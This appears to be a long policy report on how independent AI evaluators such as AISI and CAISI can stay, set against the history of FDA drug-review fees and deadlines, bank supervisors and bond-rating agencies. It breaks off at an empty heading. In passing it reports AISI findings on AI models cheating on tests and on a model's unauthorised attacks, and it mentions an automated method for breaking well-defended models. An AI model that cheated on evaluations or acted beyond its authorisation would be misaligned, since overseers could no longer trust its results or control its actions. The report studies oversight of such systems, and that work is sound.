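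Of the 19 chemical manufacturers that GAO interviewed for its 2025 report, 16 had experienced review delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed relations with customers, and six said it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. GAO did not check all of these accounts, and the sample was too small to represent the industry. An advantage for existing products can affect safety as well as profit, because an old product may be more dangerous than the new one awaiting review. Similarly, a new AI model may have better safeguards than its predecessor, and security teams may need it to find flaws before attackers do.

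A long wait would also defeat the purpose of the test. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking. If an evaluator held an American model for a year, as EPA has held most of the chemicals in its queue, anyone might be able to download an equally capable model before the test ended.

Because of these drawbacks, the best default probably depends on whether a release can be reversed. If a test is unfinished, the developer could release a closed model to a limited group of customers, with close monitoring and strict filters, until the result arrives. An open-weight release can't be limited this way, so a short, fixed extension makes more sense.

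The extension would work well only for an evaluator with spare capacity. Suppose the law adds 30 days to a 21-day deadline. If five models arrive each quarter and the evaluator can test ten, the share of late reviews falls from 32% to 6%, but if nine arrive, it falls only from 79% to 57%. The extra month would also be enough to finish all five models in the cluster.

ARI's proposal for emergencies sets a much shorter deadline, and it applies to the government. Senior officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. If they asked, the halt would continue while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. Officials would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, so an evaluator that had not started its test could rarely help them get an extension.

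Deadlines also put pressure on testers. At EPA, internal complaints alleged that managers were putting the 90-day limit ahead of possible safety risks. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* reports that the complaints led to an investigation by the agency's inspector general, who concluded that EPA lacked the resources to make sure the review process worked as intended. An AI evaluator could meet a deadline by cutting token budgets or skipping transcripts, and its report might look much the same as one based on full testing. Drug reviewers have worked to deadlines for decades, long enough for researchers to study whether rushed decisions made medicines less safe.

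## Industry fees in drug review and their effects

In 1992 the US Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charged drug companies for the review of their products. In return, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted deadlines. Reviews became much faster under the Act, but researchers still disagree about whether medicines became less safe. The Act introduced fees, deadlines and regular negotiations with industry together, so it is hard to tell which of them caused any harm.

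### Why Congress introduced the fees

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained mainly that it took too long to approve good drugs, according to Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues' *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011). In 1992 the average review took more than 29 months, and 70% of new medicines reached patients in another country first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby, but academic studies give similar review times. Companies lost sales because a drug's patent keeps running during review. People with AIDS and other serious diseases campaigned for quicker access to treatment.

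The Act was a bargain between the FDA, Congress and these groups. Companies would pay user fees, and the FDA would use the money to review drugs faster. Olson reports in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* that in 1993 the listed fee for an application was $100,000 and the agency collected $36m in all. By 1997 it was collecting $90.8m a year. Base revenue for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, is about $1.5bn before adjustments for inflation and other factors.

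### Who pays, and what the FDA promises

A company pays once when it applies to sell a drug, then pays an annual program fee for each approved product that the law covers. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, gives these rates:

| Fee | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
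| Annual program fee | $442,213 | $416,857 |

The FDA sets the rates by dividing the revenue it needs by the number of fees it expects to collect. The 2027 rates fell even though base revenue rose by almost 6%, presumably because the agency expects more payers. By law, application fees supply 20% of the total and program fees 80%.

This formula gives the FDA no direct financial reason to approve more drugs. A company owes the application fee whatever the agency decides, and extra products only spread the same total over more payers. The fees can still discourage small applicants, although the law allows some waivers. In 2025 Martin Makary, as FDA commissioner, said he would like lower fees to make applying easier for small companies, inventors and academics, RAPS reported.

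Another rule lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps tax funding above a set baseline, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. This stops Congress from replacing taxes with fees, but gives it no reason to spend more than the minimum. The National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System* found that tax funding for new drug review had stayed roughly flat, after inflation, since the Act passed. If tax funding stays at $300m while fees grow from $100m to $900m, industry's share rises from 25% to 75% without breaking the rule.

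In 2008 fees paid for about half of the $680m the FDA spent on new drug reviews. By 2022 they paid for about 65% of its work on human drugs, a slightly broader category that includes generics. Fees from all industries now supply about half of the FDA's whole budget, which also covers food and medical devices.

In return for the money, the FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was originally six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for standard ones. In 1997 the standard deadline fell to ten months. For most new drugs, the review period now starts 60 days after the application arrives, so the deadlines are eight and 12 months after submission. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, these are also the median approval times today.

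The FDA can meet its deadline either by approving the drug or by sending the company a letter that lists the problems it must fix. No law forces the agency to decide on time, and a company can't sell a drug just because the deadline has passed. But the FDA has a strong incentive to meet its deadlines, because its authority to collect fees expires every five years and Congress could refuse to renew it.

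### The talks with industry

Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates a commitment letter with drug companies that sets out the agency's goals for the next five years. It then sends the letter to Congress. Congress has renewed the Act six times, and the current version expires on 30 September 2027.

Negotiations over the next letter began in late 2025. Industry could propose specific wording, and in February 2026 it suggested revisions to a passage on data about patients' experiences, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*. Industry representatives said at a convention that June that the two sides had needed 127 sessions to agree on the letter (Orelli, 2026, *BIO 2026*). Patient and consumer groups met the FDA separately. Their seventh consultation meeting, on 20 May, was a half-hour online session to confirm that the talks with industry were over (FDA minutes, 2026).

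The proposed letter, which the FDA published on 14 August, keeps the same review-time goals for new drugs, according to RAPS. It would also let the agency extend a deadline once, at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). An extension could help reviewers who have doubts about a drug near the deadline, since they would no longer have to rush or miss it. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the deal as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it, with less hiring.

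Public comments closed on 16 October, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. After the November midterm elections, a senior FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*). If Congress missed the September deadline, the FDA would lose its authority to collect the fees that pay for many of its reviewers.

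### Did the fees make reviews faster?

The FDA's drug center had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. Part of this growth came before the fees, so some of the improvement in review times might have happened without them.

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications submitted from 1977 to 2000. They found that every 100 additional FDA staff shortened the average review by 3.3 months, and that the amount of funding mattered much more than its source. Staff numbers had been rising for about five years before the Act took effect, and reviews were already getting faster. They found no effects of the Act beyond those of the extra staff, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). The researchers estimated that if staffing had stayed at its 1980 level, the average approval would still have taken about 24 months.

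The figure of 3.3 months can't hold at every staffing level. If it did, about 730 extra staff would reduce a 24-month review to zero. New staff help most when applications are waiting in a queue, and less once each application has a team.

Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005) attributed about two-thirds of this drop, or nearly seven months, to the original Act and its first renewal. Most of the effect came by 1997.

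These findings conflict less than they seem to. Berndt and colleagues attribute to the Act all the changes that came with it, including those due to the staff it paid for, while Carpenter, Chernew and Smith asked whether the Act had any effect beyond that of the added staff. It is unclear whether Congress would have paid for the same staff from taxes. The hiring before 1992 suggests that it might have paid for some of them, but not for all, given its flat funding afterwards. Congress may, however, have held back because the fees were available.

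The fees therefore probably made reviews faster, mainly by paying for staff. That is encouraging for an understaffed AI evaluator, but it doesn't show that the money has to come from companies.

### Are drugs approved just before a deadline less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They initially reported that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious type of label warning.

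The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction a few months later. For drugs approved from 1993 to 2005, the corrected rates were 15% for the 88 approved near the deadline and 5% for the 226 others. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many as well.

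The correction left a large gap between the groups, but the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 had been misclassified, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on classifying a few drugs correctly, in a dataset where both sides had already made several mistakes.

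In a larger study three years later, Carpenter and colleagues first tested whether deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. They used 1,034 new drugs approved from 1950 to 2008 and estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month of its review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it dropped steeply after the deadline. Before the Act, there was no such peak in the sixth month.

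Standard drugs provide even better evidence. Under the 12-month deadline, approvals bunched in the twelfth month. When the deadline moved to ten months in 1997, the chance of approval in the tenth month rose sharply. This shift is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline, because the fees and the talks with industry existed before and after the change.

Carpenter and colleagues then looked at safety problems among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its novelty, the year of submission and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. If 5% of other drugs received a black-box warning, about 15% of drugs approved near a deadline would receive one. The drugs approved near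 a deadline also had more safety alerts. Companies discontinued particular dosage forms of these drugs somewhat more often, but that difference could easily be chance.

Reviewers usually finish a drug's label near the end of the process, and Carpenter and colleagues suspect that this work suffers under review deadlines. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to discuss applications and that labels were rushed. The agency also consulted its outside advisory committees less often after the deadlines began. A rushed label could harm patients even if the FDA was right to approve the drug, because doctors might not learn who shouldn't take it.

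Another possible explanation is that reviewers approve easy cases early and need all the available time for difficult ones, which would have more safety problems at any speed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar drugs and comparing drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that took equally long before the Act. These checks supported their results but can't adjust for doubts that never appeared in the data.

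FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that it contained several clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the link between deadlines and safety problems). When they corrected the data and added plausible variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. They had an interest in defending their agency, and Carpenter had an interest in defending earlier work.

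There is therefore strong evidence that deadlines make approvals bunch, but the evidence that this bunching harms patients is suggestive and disputed. Researchers would find the comparison harder to repeat now, because if half of all approvals take about as long as the deadline allows, an approval near the deadline no longer suggests an unusual rush.

### Do faster reviews lead to more side effects?

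Deadlines could also do harm by shortening reviews in general. *The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) tested this with 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. Average review times fell from 31 months for drugs approved in 1990–92 to under 17 months for those approved in 1996–2001. Olson counted the serious adverse reactions that doctors, patients and others reported to the FDA in each drug's first two years on sale, and adjusted for the drug's novelty and the number, age and health of its users.

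A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions, and 11% more reports of both hospitalisations and deaths. The 310 drugs had 96,751 serious reports in total, or about 312 each, so 12% would mean about 37 more for an average drug. They had about 57 reported deaths each, so 11% would add about six. A report means only that someone suspected the drug, and many reactions go unreported, so these figures are not counts of people the drugs harmed.

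After accounting for review speed, Olson also found little association between adverse reactions and whether a drug was submitted or approved under the fee system. This finding comes from *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that partly funded the study.

Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, asked nearly the same question and found no association between review time and adverse events. They recommended spending more on monitoring drugs after approval, because many serious side effects are too rare to appear in clinical trials. That recommendation makes sense whichever study is right.

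Withdrawals are a clearer measure of harm, but they are rare. In another 2005 paper, Berndt and colleagues found that the proportion of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons was about the same before and after the Act. This rules out a very large increase but not a moderate one. If 3% of drugs are normally withdrawn, researchers comparing 300 drugs from each period would reliably detect a rise to about 8% but often miss a doubling to 6%.

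The withdrawal rate also depends on how well a regulator finds problems after approval. *How safe are new drugs?* found no change in the share of drugs withdrawn among those approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009. Yet reports of adverse reactions rose by 799% from 1998 to 2011, while retail prescriptions rose by only 107%. The study suggests that reviews may have become less strict. But if the regulator had become better at finding dangerous drugs after approval, a steady withdrawal rate could equally mean that it was approving fewer of them.

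A 2014 study in Health Affairs counted black-box warnings as well as withdrawals. After up to 16 years on sale, 26.7% of drugs approved after the Act had one or the other, compared with 21.2% of drugs approved before it. The difference is modest, and the FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings in the meantime.

### Did the benefits outweigh the harm?

Faster reviews bring useful drugs to patients sooner, even if they also let more dangerous drugs through. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated both effects from data on sales, review times and withdrawals. They found that the Act and its early renewals were worth $7bn to $11bn to drug companies and $7bn to $20bn to consumers. The total gain of $14bn to $31bn was equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

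Philipson and colleagues calculated that the Act caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. They called this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every safety withdrawal to the Act and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. A related paper, *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007), puts the maximum harm at $5.6bn to $16.6bn, less than its lowest estimate of the benefits, $18bn.

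The bound is less extreme than it sounds, because the estimate of deaths relied on the FDA's adverse event reports, which miss most cases. The largest problem is Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004. In a 2005 Lancet study, FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

If each person who died lost ten years of life, between 14,000 and 31,000 deaths would cancel the whole gain that Philipson and colleagues estimated. At Graham's lower estimate of the number of Vioxx cases, there would be that many deaths if 16% to 35% of the cases were fatal. Graham's team put the typical fatality rate for such cases at 44%, so Vioxx alone could have reversed the result.

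That is a good reason to distrust any calculation that adds up years of ordinary decisions and includes only a rough estimate of the worst one. It doesn't show that the Act was a mistake, because a slower review might have approved Vioxx too, and a senior FDA official dismissed the death estimates as the product of a mathematical model with many assumptions.

### Money, deadlines or a seat at the talks

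If the Act did make some medicines less safe, the cause could be the fees, which may have made the FDA reluctant to offend the companies that pay them. It could also be the deadlines, which give reviewers less time, or the talks in which companies help decide what the agency promises and how it spends their fees. Each cause would call for a different remedy, so it matters which of them we can distinguish with the evidence.

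The studies provide little support for the idea that individual companies buy favours. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith also considered company size and payments to the FDA, and their results did not suggest that fees bought special treatment, according to HealthDay. Bigger companies do get faster approvals, but Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) attributed this mainly to reviewers knowing these companies from earlier applications and to the FDA favouring the first drugs for a disease, whoever made them. Their paper, *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, covered 766 new drugs.

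However, these tests measure favouritism between companies. If the fees made the FDA a little more lenient towards big and small companies alike, the tests would not detect it. Olson's finding that fees had little effect beyond review speed is more relevant, but it covers only side effects reported within two years.

The evidence is strongest against deadlines, because the deadline changed in 1997 while companies kept paying and negotiating, and the timing of approvals shifted with it. This shows that deadlines affect reviewers' behaviour, even though the safety results are disputed.

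Olson's results on speed can't settle the matter, because an agency can shorten reviews in two ways. If it hires more people, an application may spend ten months less in a queue and still get as many hours of attention. Reviewers may have to skip some of the work if the agency only sets a deadline. The Act did both, so it is hard to infer what either would do alone from the average effect of faster reviews. Even an equally thorough review can lead to more reported reactions if it is faster, since the FDA has less time to learn from patients in other countries.

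The 127 sessions gave companies plenty of opportunity to influence the FDA, but nobody can tell from these data what the agency would have promised without the talks. The FDA has negotiated its goals with industry throughout the life of the Act, so there is no period with fees and deadlines but no talks to compare against.

People who know the fee system well disagree about it. David Kessler, who helped establish the fees as FDA commissioner, thinks they have strengthened the agency on balance but warns that "subtle biases" could creep in, according to POGO, a watchdog group. Michael Carome of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told POGO that the system had tilted the FDA towards protecting industry. Carome's colleague Wolfe (2014), a co-author of the Health Affairs study, argued that the effects go beyond the money itself and probably come from changes in law, regulation and attitudes that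 accompanied the fees.

The deadlines and the talks are also linked, because companies use the talks to ask for faster and more predictable reviews. A government could separate the two by setting the deadlines itself, after hearing from companies and patients on equal terms. It could also collect fees without promising any deadline, although companies would probably resist paying more for a service that might not improve.

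### What a high fee share does and doesn't show

In 2022, the journalist Maryanne Demasi compared drug regulators for the BMJ and found that the FDA depends less on industry money than several others do.

| Regulator | Share of funding from industry |
|---|---|
| Australia: Therapeutic Goods Administration | 96% |
| European Union: European Medicines Agency | 89% |
| United Kingdom: MHRA | 86% |
| United States: FDA (human drugs) | 65% |

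A high share of funding from industry fees is a reason to look for regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees at the public's expense. According to resource dependence theory, whoever supplies most of an organisation's money may gain influence over it. The agency is also financially vulnerable if its fee income falls, as Britain's MHRA found after Brexit.

But the share shows only where the money comes from. It can rise because companies pay more or because the government pays less. If an agency gets £50m from fees and £50m from taxes, and the government cuts its contribution to £10m, industry's share rises from 50% to 83% even though companies pay nothing extra. The agency may well have become more dependent on industry, but industry has done nothing to capture it. The figures also cover different kinds of work. The European agency passes much of its fee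 income to the national regulators whose experts assess the drugs.

A company's power over a regulator depends on whether it can withhold the money. If the law sets the fee and a company can't sell its drug without the regulator's approval, it has to pay even a regulator that often rejects drugs. A company has much more power if it can choose between reviewers or help set the terms of the next budget. The FDA negotiates a new deal with industry every five years, while EU legislation sets the European agency's fees without a recurring negotiation. The FDA may therefore be easier for companies to influence, even though its fee share, at 65%, is lower than the European agency's.

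The most direct evidence of capture would be a fee-funded regulator approving drugs that an equally well-staffed, tax-funded one would reject under the same deadlines. The four regulators in the table can't provide that comparison, because all of them get most of their drug-review money from industry. A wholly tax-funded regulator might not be free of industry influence either, since companies can lobby the politicians who set its budget.

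## Dependence on companies and on government for money and access

An AI evaluator needs companies' models, so it can depend on companies even if it takes no money from them. It depends on its government for its budget, its leaders and often its permission to publish. Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), covers all these dependencies. It holds that organisations tend to do what their suppliers want, and that some suppliers have much more influence than others.

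### What gives a supplier influence

According to Pfeffer and Salancik, a supplier's influence grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to withhold it, and the lack of alternatives. A resource can be important even if it takes up little of the budget, as with electricity, which is a small part of an office's costs but which the office can't work without.

The three conditions combine roughly by multiplication, though Pfeffer and Salancik gave no such formula. Suppose a company supplies 20% of an agency's budget. The agency thinks a harsh report would carry a 25% chance of the company withdrawing, and it could replace half of the lost money. Its expected loss is 20% × 25% × 50%, or 2.5% of its budget. If the law forces the company to pay, the chance of withdrawal is zero and so is the expected loss, however large the company's share.

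Regulatory capture can also happen without this dependence. Companies can lobby the politicians who oversee an agency, officials may come to share the industry's outlook, and staff may hope for jobs at the companies they oversee. These problems need different remedies. A compulsory fee stops companies from threatening to withhold money, but it doesn't change the views of an official who believes the industry needs less oversight.

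### Banks that could choose their supervisor

The US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings institutions from 1989 to 2011 and relied on their fees for funding. A lender could change its supervisor by changing its charter, the licence that determines which agency oversees it. In March 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved from another federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, to OTS. Countrywide executives later told The Washington Post that OTS had presented itself as the less antagonistic supervisor.

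Washington Mutual, the largest institution supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), paid the agency at least $30m a year. That was 12% to 15% of OTS's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank from 2004 to 2008, but the agency did little to make it fix them. Until February 2008, OTS rated the bank 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Washington Mutual collapsed that September, in the largest bank failure in American history.

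The examiners had found the problems, but the agency's leaders failed to act on what they knew, so more examinations would probably not have helped. An AI evaluator that depends on companies might likewise run excellent tests and then understate the problems it finds.

A second agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), took a harsher view of Washington Mutual in 2008 and pressed OTS to lower the bank's rating. The bank had to pay insurance premiums to the FDIC whichever agency supervised it, so it could not punish the FDIC by switching supervisors. But the FDIC also stood to lose billions if the bank failed, which was reason enough to be strict.

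This case can't prove that the fees made OTS lenient. OTS also had leaders who openly favoured lighter regulation. In 2003 its director posed for a photograph with a chainsaw and a stack of paper that represented banking rules. Supervisors funded in other ways missed serious problems too. When Congress abolished OTS in 2010, it gave most of the agency's work to the OCC, which is also funded by bank fees, but it restricted troubled banks' freedom to change charters. Congress therefore seems to have worried more about banks switching supervisors than about the fees.

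Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) made a much better comparison in *Inconsistent Regulators*. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks also reported worse assets and held more capital under federal examiners, and more banks failed in states with more lenient examiners.

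State agencies rely heavily on fees from the banks they charter, and those banks can switch to a national charter. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which supply the federal examiners, do not normally charge state banks for examinations. The results therefore fit resource dependence theory, but Agarwal and colleagues instead linked the state examiners' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to having fewer resources. They found no support for self-interest as an explanation, including the hope of a job at a bank. The study is therefore only weak evidence that fees made state examiners more lenient, although its evidence that they were more lenient is strong.

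### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies provide a more direct test. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings of company bonds, but then it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had already made this change, so Moody's rating of the same bond could serve as a benchmark.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. Once issuers paid S&P instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general change in the economy is a poor explanation for this, because it would presumably have affected both agencies' ratings.

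S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality. Issuers of these bonds had the most to offer in return for a generous rating, or the most to gain from one. The higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, since S&P may have been too strict before, but it is hard to explain why only these bonds' ratings rose unless the fees influenced them.

In each of these cases, the payer could take its business elsewhere. A drug company can't do this if it wants to sell a medicine in the United States, which may be why researchers have found little sign that individual companies buy favours from the FDA. An AI developer also can't easily find another government evaluator in its own country, but under a voluntary system it can decline government evaluation. It could also choose a lenient private auditor if the law let it decide who tests its models.

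An evaluator also depends more on each company when fewer companies pay for it. If the five companies with American testing agreements split its costs equally, each would supply 20% of its funding, a larger share than OTS got from Washington Mutual.

### What AI evaluators receive from companies

The British and American evaluators don't charge for tests, but they receive several other things from AI companies. The table rates each by Pfeffer and Salancik's three conditions, and these ratings are judgements.

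| Resource | Importance for testing | Can a company withhold it? | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Essential for pre-deployment tests | Yes | None |
| Computing credits | Low for AISI | Yes | Public computers, paid cloud services |
| Technical help | Moderate | Yes | Universities, security firms, own staff |
| Experienced staff | Very high | Partly, by paying them more | Few |
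| Research money | Low | Yes | Governments, charities |

Evaluators depend on others most for access to unreleased models, since only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model. American companies are also free to refuse, and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 did not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

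A company can put pressure on an evaluator without ending their agreement. It could provide a model three days before release instead of three weeks, or leave the safeguards on during testing. The evaluator might find it hard to tell whether this was punishment or the result of a busy release schedule, and it would have little to complain about in public.

However, companies also benefit from the arrangement, which gives the evaluator some influence over them. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists helping developers strengthen their systems as one purpose of the collaboration. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the national security expertise of the two institutes and their partner agencies as "uniquely held". A company that withdrew would lose this free expert help and might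 have to explain its decision to customers and journalists.

AISI's record suggests that its need for access has not stopped it from publishing critical findings. In February 2026 it published an automated way of breaking the best-defended models, and it later published its findings on cheating and on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks. OpenAI still gave it early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This is encouraging, but outsiders cannot tell how many findings AISI softened or left out.

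A foreign government can also interfere with access. AISI lost early access to American models for 17 days when the White House intervened, and good relations with every developer would not have prevented this.

### Computing, technical help and staff

Computing credits matter less because there are other suppliers and AISI can already use public computers. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic have offered dedicated computing for a research fund that AISI leads, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. An evaluator without public computers would depend more on such gifts, especially for tests that need a billion tokens per attempt.

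Technical help can influence what an evaluator tests. In May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with CAISI and AISI. It planned to work with CAISI to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for testing AI systems. It also agreed with AISI to work on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and to study how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations.

This makes some sense for an institute with few staff. When CAISI expanded its agreements with companies, its director, Chris Fall, said they "help us scale our work", according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. But a company that helps build a test will know what it covers, and may train its models on similar tasks. It may also, in good faith, suggest tests for problems it already knows how to fix. As with Scale AI's chemistry questions, an evaluator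 can limit the damage by writing some tasks that the company never sees.

UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* is a short announcement that lists the areas of work. Neither it nor Microsoft's longer account covers financial terms, control over publication, or ownership of the resulting tests. There is no sign that Microsoft pays AISI, but the public can't tell whether Microsoft can delay a report about its own models. AISI could settle this by publishing the agreement with any sensitive details removed.

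AISI also expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, in February 2026. Having several partners makes AISI less dependent on any one of them, but each new partner is another company whose products it may have to criticise.

Companies also influence the supply of staff, even when they give evaluators nothing. Most people who know how to train and test frontier models have worked at an AI company, and companies can hire them back for far more than a government pays. Paul Christiano, the American center's head of AI safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI, and AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind early on. An evaluator that refused to hire such people would avoid some conflicts of interest, but it would probably run worse tests.

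### Company money in AISI's research fund

AI companies do give money to one programme that AISI leads, the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers who study how to make AI systems follow human intentions. It launched in July 2025 with over £15m. By February 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

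OpenAI therefore supplied about a fifth of the fund, and nearly half of the £12m added since the launch. That is a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to OTS. Anthropic, AWS and Microsoft also support the fund, along with the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and several charities and investors. Their individual contributions are not public, so the companies' total share could be much higher than a fifth.

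But this money goes to researchers, not to AISI's testers. If OpenAI had withdrawn its £5.6m, the fund could not have paid for as many projects, but AISI would still have had its own £66m a year. The fund has many other backers and could look for more. By Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions, OpenAI has some influence over the fund and little over AISI's tests.

A donor might also influence which research the fund supports. OpenAI board member Zico Kolter sits on the fund's advisory board, alongside independent academics. But the selection process would make it hard to steer money towards a particular project. AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the shortlist in depth before 60 won grants.

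Influence over the general direction is more plausible. AI companies can use alignment research to build better products, whereas a test that reveals a dangerous flaw mainly creates trouble for them. A government institute that can easily raise company money for alignment research but not for testing may gradually do more alignment research. There is no evidence that this has happened at AISI, which continued to publish many tests after the donations. Still, the gift looks like a conflict of interest because AISI tests the donor's models. Another public body could run the fund just as well, which would reduce that concern.

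### Government as a supplier

An evaluator usually depends more on its own government than on any company. The government supplies nearly all of the evaluator's money and can cut that funding or refuse to increase it, and usually no other funder could replace it. It also supplies things that no company can, such as security clearances, secret intelligence and legal authority.

Congress decides how much money the American center gets, while the president's administration chooses its director, sets its tasks and can stop it from publishing. The White House can therefore put pressure on the center without changing its budget.

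The center's official role also makes it rather friendly to industry. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. One of its jobs is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. An official could end up serving the companies just by following these instructions faithfully, without any lobbying, job offers or money.

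### Pressure on the American center in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but he was out within days. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction while he was still joining, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Transformer reported instead that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic.

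MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a similar Washington Post account, in which the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The department must have known this when it chose him, so the White House probably overruled it. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

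Burns therefore lost the job because of his links to a company, the opposite of what capture theory predicts. But officials who remove a director over a quarrel with one developer could also expect the next director to be hard on that developer or easy on its rivals. Either bias would make the center's findings less trustworthy.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over in late April and resigned in July. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that NIST director Arvind Raman would also serve as the center's acting director. The center still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News.

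In May, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website that described the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June, Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, which assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Commerce Department declined to say why the order gave the center no role, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

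About a week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The center could still test models and share the results inside the government. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story.

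Some secrecy can be justified, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But the center could have removed the dangerous details and published the rest. AISI had already published its findings on Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April.

### What the center published after the halt

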